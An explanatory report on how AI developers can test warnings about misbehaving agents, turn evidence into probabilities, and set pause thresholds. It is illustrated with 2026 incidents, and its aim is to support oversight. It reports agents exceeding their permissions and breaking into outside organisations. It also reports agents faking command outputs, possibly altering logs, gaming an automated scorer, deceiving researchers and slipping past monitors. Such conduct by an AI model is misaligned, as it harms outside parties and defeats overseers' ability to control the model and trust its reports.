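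Most of the tournament questions were resolved within a year, so forecasters found out whether they had been right. A danger with a 1% chance of occurring each year would give feedback about once a century. Forecasters could also look up how often similar events had occurred, but a new AI model may have no good precedent. The organisers supplied the questions, whereas a warning cadre has to notice that there is a question to ask.

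The Brier score is poorly suited to rare dangers. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 2%. A forecaster who always says 2% will have an average score of 0.0196, while one who always says 0% will have an only slightly worse score of 0.0200. A company that rewarded its forecasters for good Brier scores might never notice that some of them had dismissed the danger completely.

Forecasting training still suits the small questions that come up every week. Before testing a report, each member of the cadre can privately write down the probability that it is real. The imaginary company with 200 reports a year would then have 200 answers to compare with the estimates. If a fifth of the reports that someone rated at 5% turn out to be real, that person needs to take such reports more seriously. This skill may not extend to estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

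### A curriculum for an AI developer

New members of the cadre, and the reserves who share its on-call rota, could take a four-week course alongside their other work. Nobody has tested a course like this, so the company should treat the first version as a trial.

| Week | Subject | Main exercise |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Reading agent transcripts | Find the first action outside the agent's permitted scope in 30 transcripts, half of which contain none |
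| **2** | Broken tests and evasive models | Classify 20 odd results, then compare reasons with a partner |
| **3** | Automated monitors | Compare 20 summaries with the raw logs and find what the summaries left out |
| **4** | Working under pressure | Run a premortem, go on call with an experienced member and handle a rehearsed signal |
| **Afterwards** | Keeping in practice | An hour a week on new cases, and a longer session for each new model |

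Trainees reading a transcript should start with the task and the agent's permissions, then look at what the agent did (its commands, network requests and file changes), and read its stated reasoning last. A fluent explanation can make an odd action look normal, as peralice found with Fable 5.2.

People are also tempted to skim long transcripts. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites an estimate that, for 24% to 36% of the cancers they missed, radiologists had not searched the relevant area. It also reports that people were more accurate when they saw an image in segments. Dividing a transcript into blocks and ticking off each one might help too, although the experiment used pictures rather than text.

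A broken test and a model that evades the test can both produce an impossibly good score or a task that ends early. Trainees can learn to tell them apart by practising on pairs of cases that look alike at first but differ in the details below.

| What to look at | Suggests a broken test | Suggests evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the task can be done as intended | A competent person who follows the instructions also fails | A person or an earlier model can do it properly |
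| What the model did about the flaw | It reported the flaw, or showed no sign of having noticed it | It used the flaw and left this out of its account |
| What happens after someone repairs the flaw | The odd result disappears | The model looks for another way around the task |

The library should include cases where a test was flawed and the model exploited the flaw. Trainees may think they have solved such a case when they find the flaw, so they need to learn to go on and check what the model did with it.

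Reviewers can't read every log, so they have to learn which of a monitor's summaries to check. They should check a summary if it repeats the model's reasons without listing its actions, doesn't point to specific lines in the log, or covers a period with missing records. They should also check it if the model could have altered the log, or if the monitor is a version of the same model and may share its blind spots. Half the summaries in the exercise should be accurate, because trainees who learn to distrust all of them will try to read every log in full and run out of time before they reach the important one.

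## Testing a claim within hours or days

When a report reaches the warning cadre, somebody has to find out whether the reported signal is real, and what it means, before the danger arrives. This quick check is called *verification*. It can follow six steps, each with a deadline counted from when the report comes in.

| Step | Urgent claim | Any other claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the claim in a form that could be false | 1 hour | 1 hour |
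| 2. Preserve the data | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3. Sort the claim by possible harm and speed | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4. List rival explanations | 2 hours | 1 working day |
| 5. Run the test that best separates them | 8 hours | 2 working days |
| 6. Report a probability and what would change it | 8 hours | 2 working days |

No organisation uses exactly this list. The deadlines and the sorting draw on the rules for reporting epidemics and on drug safety. The fourth and fifth steps come from intelligence analysis. The number of hours is a guess that a company should correct after its first few drills. The first three steps have the same deadline for every claim because nobody knows which claims are urgent until someone has sorted them.

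### The first hour

Suppose a tester writes, "The model is trying to escape." Nobody could disprove this within days. The person on call should turn it into something like "Between 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. on Tuesday, an agent in evaluation 12 sent a request that reached a server outside the test network." Network records could show that this is false. The agent's reason for sending the request belongs in a separate claim, since the agent may have sent it without trying to escape. The tester should approve the new wording, in case it leaves out what worried them.

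Some claims are hard to test this quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. The claim that a model is safe is therefore as hard to test in two days as the claim that it is dangerous. If a reporter raises a concern this broad, the cadre can ask what the reporter would expect to see in the next month if the concern is right, and test that.

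Repairs can destroy evidence, so someone should first copy the transcripts, network records and alerts to a place that neither the agents nor the staff involved can change. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, but by then agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that stored it. The outside investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they couldn't rule it out. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock.

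The model itself is also evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, which was a reasonable precaution but meant that investigators couldn't run it again under slightly different conditions. A company could keep a sealed copy that a few named people can run in isolation.

### Sorting by harm and speed

Governments already sort alarming reports against the clock. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, national authorities should be able to assess any urgent event within 48 hours. They answer four questions:

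1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. For smallpox and a few other diseases, it must do so whatever the answers.

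The questions are quick to answer because none requires a diagnosis. If a cluster of unexplained pneumonia appears, a health ministry can answer yes to the first two while the laboratory is still looking for the cause. The standard for notifying can be low because notification doesn't declare an emergency. The WHO's director-general decides that separately.

National offices do not all answer the questions the same way. Thomas Haustein and colleagues (2011) asked the offices that make these assessments to judge ten invented events. For the five events that an expert panel considered notifiable, a median of 82% of the offices agreed with the panel. For the other five, about half did. The offices mostly erred towards reporting, which is the better error when a second check takes little effort. A country that wants to avoid trade restrictions still has a reason to answer slowly, as does a company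 close to a launch.

An AI developer could ask four questions of its own. Could the harm be serious? Does the behaviour differ from what the team expected before the test? Could the harm affect people outside the company? Could it happen, or get much worse, within two days? The claim would be urgent if the answer to any two were yes. The failed isolation that OpenAI's staff saw on June 27 would probably have qualified as urgent.

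Unlike a health ministry facing one strange outbreak, drug-safety regulators receive far more reports of side effects than they can investigate. The European Medicines Agency's guidance separates *validation*, *prioritisation* and *assessment*. To validate a signal, reviewers check whether the evidence justifies a closer look, for example whether the symptoms began after the patient took the drug and whether the leaflet already lists them. They then prioritise it by how severe the effect is and how many patients it could affect. Finally, they assess it in depth, using clinical trials and other studies. Assessment can take months, and regulators have up to 30 days just to confirm that a validated signal needs it.

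Those deadlines are far too long for agents that can break into a company over a weekend, but the order is worth copying. Ranking by severity puts weak evidence of a terrible harm ahead of strong evidence of a trivial one. Checking first for duplicates and known problems saves time, but the shuttle's O-rings showed that labelling a problem "known" can be dangerous. Before closing a report because the problem is already known, the reviewer should check that it has not got worse.

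### Finding the test that separates the explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought that analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then collect evidence for it. In his method, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, analysts first list every plausible explanation. They then compare each piece of evidence with each explanation in a table and look for what doesn't fit. Heuer advised them to favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

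For the request from evaluation 12, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | An agent chose to send it | An installed program sent it automatically | An engineer sent it while repairing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request went to a public code-sharing site | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No engineer was logged in | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| The same request appears when the environment runs with no agent and no engineer in it | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

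The first piece of evidence fits all three explanations, so it can't help anyone choose between them, even though it may have alarmed the tester most. The log-in records take a few minutes to check and could rule out the engineer. The third row is the best test of the two explanations that would remain, because it takes perhaps an hour and only one of them predicts that the request will recur. If it doesn't recur, an agent becomes more likely, although the cause could still be a program that contacts the site only once a day.

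Experiments give little support to Heuer's full method. In a 2008 study by Paul Lehner and colleagues with 24 participants, the method reduced people's tendency to favour their first explanation, but only among those without experience of intelligence analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Dhami and colleagues found in a related 2019 study that trained analysts often did not follow all the steps.

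Mandel and his colleagues did find a way to reduce the analysts' errors. Many analysts had given probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Rescaling each person's answers so that they did, and then averaging several people's answers, cut the average error by 61%. The task was artificial, with a correct answer that real cases seldom have, but the method takes little effort. If a member of the cadre gives three explanations 50%, 40% and 30%, dividing each by 1.2 turns them into about 42%, 33% and 25%. Three members can do this separately and average the results. A company could therefore keep Heuer's list of explanations and the search for a test that distinguishes between them, but leave out adding up the table.

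A test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute shows why the separating test matters. The institute asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it sent malicious code to a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created fake accounts in a failed attempt to persuade the owner to accept it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*.

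In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and someone who had read only the transcripts might have accepted this as an innocent explanation for the attacks. If that mistake had caused the attacks, telling the model the truth should have made them rarer. The institute told it explicitly that a real person was at the other end, and the rate of attacks did not fall. The model may not have believed this, so the result isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding.

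A tester who repeats a run to see whether a behaviour recurs also needs enough repetitions. If a behaviour appeared in 9 of 43 runs and nothing has changed, there is still about a 10% chance that it won't appear in ten more (0.79 to the power of 10). Over 20 more runs, that chance falls to about 1%.

### Judging the person who gives the warning

When the evidence is thin, it is sensible to ask how much the person reporting it knows. Clarke and Eddy's checklist, which they call the *Cassandra Coefficient*, covers the warner and three other things:

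- **The warner.** Clarke and Eddy look for proven expertise, reliance on data, a habit of questioning accepted views and a sense of personal responsibility. Many of their Cassandras also had an off-putting manner.
- **The decision-maker.** The person who should act may not understand the subject, or may think that it is somebody else's job.
- **The issue.** People dismiss dangers that have never occurred before, sound outlandish or are too large to take in.
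- **The critics.** Those who reject the warning may have a career invested in the accepted view, demand complete proof or lack relevant expertise.

The checklist doesn't produce a probability, despite its name. Much of it concerns why people ignore warnings, not whether the warnings are true. A manager who thinks a problem belongs to another department will ignore true and false warnings alike. Those items are useful for deciding who should receive a report, but they aren't evidence that the report is true.

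The main weakness of the checklist is that, like the cases in the book, it comes only from people who proved right, with no comparison group of confident people who proved wrong. Suppose 90% of the people who were right about a disaster were experts who relied on data. If 75% of the confident people who were wrong also fit that description, finding that a warner fits it should raise a 2% chance of danger only to about 2.4%. If only 9% of them did, the same finding should raise it to about 17%. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth without studying the people who were wrong.

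A company can collect its own comparison group. Before testing each report, the cadre could record a few facts about the reporter, such as whether they saw the event themselves and how well they know the system. It could later compare the reports that proved true with those that didn't. With only about ten real dangers a year, the comparison will take several years to become informative.

Until then, it is probably most useful to ask the reporter directly what they saw themselves, what someone told them, how the system normally behaves, and what would change their mind. A history of false alarms deserves less weight than it usually gets. If only 5% of reports are true, a typical reporter has a 77% chance of being wrong five times in a row (0.95 to the power of 5), so five false alarms hardly distinguish a careless reporter from a good one.

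### From a test result to a probability

Suppose that 2% of claims of a certain kind turn out to be real dangers, and that a test flags 90% of the real ones but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 20 are real and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless claims. Only 18 of the 116 flagged claims are real, or about 16%. *Bayes' rule* gives the same answer in one line:

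(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

Many people would guess closer to 90% because they confuse the share of real dangers that the test flags with the share of flagged claims that are real.

Further results are easier to combine using odds, which start here at 2 to 98. A positive result is nine times as likely for a real danger as for a harmless claim (90% ÷ 10%), so it multiplies the first number by nine and gives 18 to 98. A second positive result from an independent test makes it 162 to 98, or about 62%. In this example, a negative result is also nine times as likely for a harmless claim as for a real danger, so one positive and one negative cancel out and leave the probability at 2%.

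"Independent" here means that a harmless claim the first test wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless claim to be flagged by the second. Tests often aren't independent. For example, two monitors may run on the same AI model, or two experts may have read the same misleading log. Suppose that, of the claims the first test flagged, the second flags 95% of the real ones and half of the harmless ones, instead of 10%. Both tests then flag about 17 real claims and 49 harmless ones, so the probability that a claim flagged by both is real is about 26%, not 62%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at 16%.

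A team can measure this overlap by running both tests on old cases that proved harmless and counting how often both are wrong about the same case. Basing the second test on different evidence also helps. If the first test used the agent's transcript, the second could use network records that the agent could not edit.

The base rate, meaning the share of similar claims that turn out to be true, matters as much as the tests. If the base rate is 5%, one positive result raises the probability that the claim is true to 32%. If it is 0.5%, the same result raises it to only 4%. A team that has seen few reports of a given kind should give the probability for both a low and a high base rate. The test's accuracy will usually have been measured on planted cases, so the figures may overstate how well it works on real ones.

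The final report can be very short: "We put the chance that an agent deliberately contacted an outside server at 26%. Tonight we will run the environment without an agent. If the request recurs, our estimate will fall to about 3%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to about 60%." The two future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, should average out to the present one. They do if the team thinks there is a 60% chance that the request will recur (0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 60% ≈ 26%). If they didn't, the team would already have a reason to change its estimate. The report should leave out what the company ought to do, since that also depends on the downsides of acting and waiting.

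### The outside investigation of August 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let outsiders quickly test what its agents had done. On July 29, nine days after finding evidence of the agents' role, the company agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They published their report on August 26. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

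They needed the credits because there was far too much to read. The data included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of *tokens* (short pieces of text) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. AI agents did most of the analysis and searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had time to read only a little of what the agents wrote.

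The investigators found a good way to check whether they had the right data. On their second visit, they took 100 random messages from the agents' board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. The roughly 285 transcripts they had then therefore covered a minority of what had happened, and OpenAI's own larger check put the share at about 30%. OpenAI then supplied many more transcripts. When the investigators repeated the check on their third visit, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six others. Without this check, they might have published confident conclusions based on only about a third of the evidence.

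The work changed the explanation of the breach. OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for answers to the test. But according to Redwood Research, the agents had found a way to generate the answer to any task within four hours. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. The investigators concluded that about 700 agents joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main reason for breaking in.

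The reliability of such conclusions depends partly on the AI agents that did the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5% of the activity in the attack. One agent described a malicious code change with an innocuous label but didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. A second opinion from the same model isn't an independent test, because it may share the first one's bias. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis would have helped.

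The records were also imperfect, because agents had faked some of the recorded results of their commands in at least 96 transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI chose the dates to investigate and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

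Critics thought these terms were too restrictive for anyone to call the investigation independent. They objected that three people were too few, that OpenAI had excluded the earlier and later break-ins on its own systems, and that nobody could run the model responsible for most of the attack. Some pointed out that the company could decline to invite the investigators back. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the main period they studied. Others wanted the access that government investigators get after a plane crash.

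The investigators explained in a footnote why they accepted. METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and they didn't want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They admit that these concerns influenced their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also thought it valuable for outsiders to be involved early, and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked.

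The critics are right that a company under investigation shouldn't set the questions. But the likely alternative in August was OpenAI's own account alone, and the investigators disclosed the limits prominently enough for readers to allow for them. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13, but it provides no evidence about whether OpenAI handled its warnings well, which was outside its scope.

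### Fuller inquiries

METR had already said it would prefer companies to log every incident of this kind and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under the proposal, independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They would ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause.

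To answer such questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also train versions of a model without certain data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts.

A narrow first inquiry needs a second one, as Anthropic's experience shows. After the Hugging Face breach, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied on AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found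 those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is a sensible check, but a weak one with only four cases, because a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

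METR agreed to investigate these incidents too, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the investigation will initially last eight weeks, and METR and Anthropic can extend it. METR can see transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it.

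Anthropic also has less control over publication than it did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, which they based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the arrangement for METR's embedded team no longer includes a veto.

Outside tests would also be faster if companies agreed better terms in advance. Four weeks passed between OpenAI's agreement with the investigators and their report, but the investigators spent only six days on site. Much of the remaining time went on requests for data, successive drafts and negotiations over redactions. A company could settle the scope, the data and the redaction rules with an outside team before an incident, so that the team can start work the day it happens.

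## Deciding when a warning is enough to act on

When the cadre reports a probability, someone with authority still has to decide whether to stop anything. Weather forecasters often use the *cost-loss rule* for such decisions. It compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that pausing a training run costs *C*. If the company carries on, there is a probability *p* of a harm that causes a loss *L*. A pause that always works costs *C* whether or not the danger was real, while carrying on costs *p* × *L* on average. The company should therefore pause if

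*p* > *C* / *L*

If a pause costs $5 million and would prevent a $200 million loss, the threshold is 2.5%. But most precautions fail some of the time. If the pause prevents the harm in only a fraction *e* of cases, it saves *p* × *e* × *L* on average, and the threshold rises to *C* / (*e* × *L*). If the pause works half the time, the threshold is 5%.

The rule can also justify carrying on. At a probability of 1%, continuing costs $2 million on average, which is less than the pause.

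The decision to act has to rest on the probability of the harm rather than the probability of the unusual event that prompted the warning. In the earlier example, the cadre put the chance that an agent had deliberately contacted an outside server at 26%. If one in four such agents would cause the loss, the chance of harm is 6.5%, which is still enough to justify the pause.

Managers often want proof before acting on a warning, as they did before the Challenger launch. A manager who takes proof to mean 95% certainty is treating the pause as though it cost $190 million. Suppose 100 warnings arrive, each with a 10% chance of being right. Ignoring them all would cost $2 billion on average. Pausing for every one would cost $500 million, plus an average of $1 billion for the half of the harm that the pauses failed to prevent.

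About 90 of those 100 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. Managers should know this before they adopt the rule, or the first few unnecessary pauses will look like incompetence.

### Where the rule breaks down

Some losses have no market price, so governments put a value on preventing a death. American transport regulators set it at more than $13 million. At that value, a harm that killed 50 people would be a loss of at least $650 million, and a $5 million pause that worked half the time would be worthwhile if the chance of the harm were above about 1.5%. People who find such prices offensive can instead ask how many unnecessary pauses they would accept to prevent one such disaster.

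The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. If its agents break into other businesses, those businesses bear much of the damage. A company that expected to pay only $50 million of a $200 million loss would set its threshold at 10% instead of 2.5%, even for a pause that always worked. The rule protects the public only if *L* includes the public's losses.

The rule is harder to apply to irreversible harm because it relies on averages. Averages suit a company that can absorb a loss and carry on, but no later gains can make up for the end of the company, let alone of humanity. If the loss is unlimited, the threshold falls to zero and any far-fetched story justifies stopping everything. It is better to set a maximum acceptable probability for such harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case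 should make losing control of AI a national priority. That is far short of proof, but it is much too high a limit for a single experiment, because a 5% chance of losing just $100 million is already enough to justify spending $5 million on prevention.

The probabilities may also be unreliable. If two equally trustworthy experts say 1% and 9%, the rule uses their average of 5%, which looks more reliable than it is. When the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, a quick test or a smaller precaution is usually better than an argument about the average. People who know the threshold may lower their estimates to just below it, so the people making the estimates should not be responsible for the launch.

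### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

The simple rule treats each warning separately, so it leaves out the added harm from each false alarm if people stop listening after several. Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on how large that harm is.

In the early 2020s, the US National Weather Service warned of roughly 60% of tornadoes, on average less than ten minutes ahead, and about 70% of its warnings were false alarms. Forecasters can change the balance between missed tornadoes and false alarms without getting better at forecasting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the economist Kevin Simmons, who said in 2017 that forecasters' skill had not changed but that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". They raised fewer false alarms, missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take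 cover.

Simmons thought this had some merit because of his 2009 study with Dan Sutter, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compared tornadoes in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap from the average), a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer lead times, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to get longer lead times, or the reverse.

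Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Simmons and Sutter accounted for some of these differences, such as the number of mobile homes, but a comparison between places can't rule them all out. They also measured casualties, not whether people ignored warnings.

Studies differ on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents' beliefs about the false-alarm ratio bore little relation to the actual ratio, so it is unclear how the ratio could have influenced them. Later surveys in the southeastern states found no link between a county's actual ratio and whether people took shelter. Earlier, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found little sign of a "cry wolf" effect among South Carolina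 residents after two hurricanes that prompted evacuation orders but came ashore elsewhere.

In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads after receiving advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

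The effect therefore seems real in some settings but is probably modest. It might be stronger in a company, where the same few managers receive every warning. But a company can tell those managers the probability beforehand and explain afterwards why the warning was reasonable, which isn't possible with a siren. If an unnecessary pause makes later responses worse, at an expected cost of $1 million, the threshold in the first example rises from 2.5% to about 3%. Such a small rise is a poor reason to demand proof before acting, though the effect is a good reason to explain false alarms.

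### Turning a probability into a decision

A threshold has no effect unless someone is allowed to act on it. *Stop authority* is a person's recognised right to halt an operation without first getting permission. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who spots a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, so workers have no reason to wait until they are sure.

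Since 2013, American offshore drilling rules have required companies to let any worker stop a task that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The right alone is not enough, because workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig already had it in 2010, and federal investigators found that nobody used it despite several warning signs before the explosion that killed 11 people. Stopping a whole well is a much bigger step for a junior worker than calling a team leader.

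An AI developer can make the first step small too. Anyone on call could pause one evaluation for a day, with no penalty if the alarm proves false. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should have to agree before the evaluation restarts. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts also makes pausing the default.

Larger steps need *action thresholds*, which are levels of evidence, set in advance, at which a named person must take a specific action. The thresholds below assume a loss of $200 million and precautions that work half the time. The costs are invented, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

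| Step | Cost | Threshold | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one evaluation for a day | $50,000 | 0.05% | Person on call |
| Pause all similar evaluations for a week | $1 million | 1% | Head of security |
| Pause the model's training for two weeks | $5 million | 5% | Head of research |
| Postpone the release by a month | $20 million | 20% | Chief executive |

Each probability should cover only the harm that the step could prevent while it lasts. A one-day pause can't prevent a break-in next month, but it gives people a day to find out whether they need a longer pause. The last threshold would be much lower for a model that could do billions of dollars of damage after its release.

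Small, reversible steps are useful because they take little evidence to justify. A 0.3% chance that an agent will break into another company tonight would not justify a two-week pause, but it is six times the threshold for a one-day pause. If the next test finds nothing, the evaluation can restart in the morning.

Managers should agree on the thresholds before anyone knows which launch they will affect, as with an error budget. Someone will eventually want to change a threshold, sometimes for good reasons, so changes should need the board's approval and should not apply to a warning the cadre is already testing.

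A manager should still be able to overrule a warning that has passed its threshold, because no table covers every case. But the manager should have to give a written reason the same day. Under the cost-loss rule, that reason must be that the chance of harm is lower than the cadre thinks, the loss is smaller, the precaution won't work, or it costs more than the table assumes. The manager should state which estimate is wrong, what it should be and what evidence would change their mind. The OpenAI executives who answered a complaint about missing monitors by citing the release schedule addressed only the cost of the precaution.

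A note that gives a sensible reason is the best defence for a manager whose reasonable decision turned out badly. Lawyers may still object to such notes because they might look bad in court.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their work in 2026.

| Date | What the company stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its next model was a more capable hacker |
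| Announced August 31 | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in internal tests |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January | No incident, by its own account |

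OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause gave staff time to strengthen the test environments and extend monitoring. The work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though the company gives no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the breach had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. The pause was narrow, since OpenAI continued other research and training and its products ran without interruption for customers.

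During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. Attacking the new defences before restarting is better than waiting a fixed number of days, and OpenAI's responders had needed to do this in July. But the company judged the result itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified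 this.

The shelved release is the clearest case in the table of a company acting on an early warning, because tests showed the signs before any customer had the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization".

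OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it makes better slides and spreadsheets but gives no figures on whether it stays within its permissions. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, and it was the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, so crossing one of its thresholds leads to more safeguards rather than a halt. This is reasonable if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI decides whether they are.

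### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set an action threshold by committing the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. A pause now depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its rivals.

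Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change as a broken promise, and some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some of its employees had told outsiders that the pledge was binding.

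In terms of the cost-loss rule, Anthropic is arguing that a pause by one company isn't very effective. If a rival would soon build an equally dangerous model, the pause might prevent the harm only one time in ten, and the probability of harm needed to justify a $5 million pause would rise from 2.5% to 25%. This is a serious argument about models that could be dangerous in anyone's hands, but it doesn't apply to a company's own tests. If Anthropic stops an unsafe evaluation, its agents can't use that evaluation to break into anyone's systems, whatever its rivals do.

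Anthropic seems to have made a similar distinction in practice. It paused some of its training environments after its models broke into real organisations, although no pledge required it to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its test environments, and that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OODA Loop adds that some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. But the pause came after the harm. Anthropic has admitted that its audits before release did not warn it of misalignment this severe, and an action threshold can't help if the tests give no warning.

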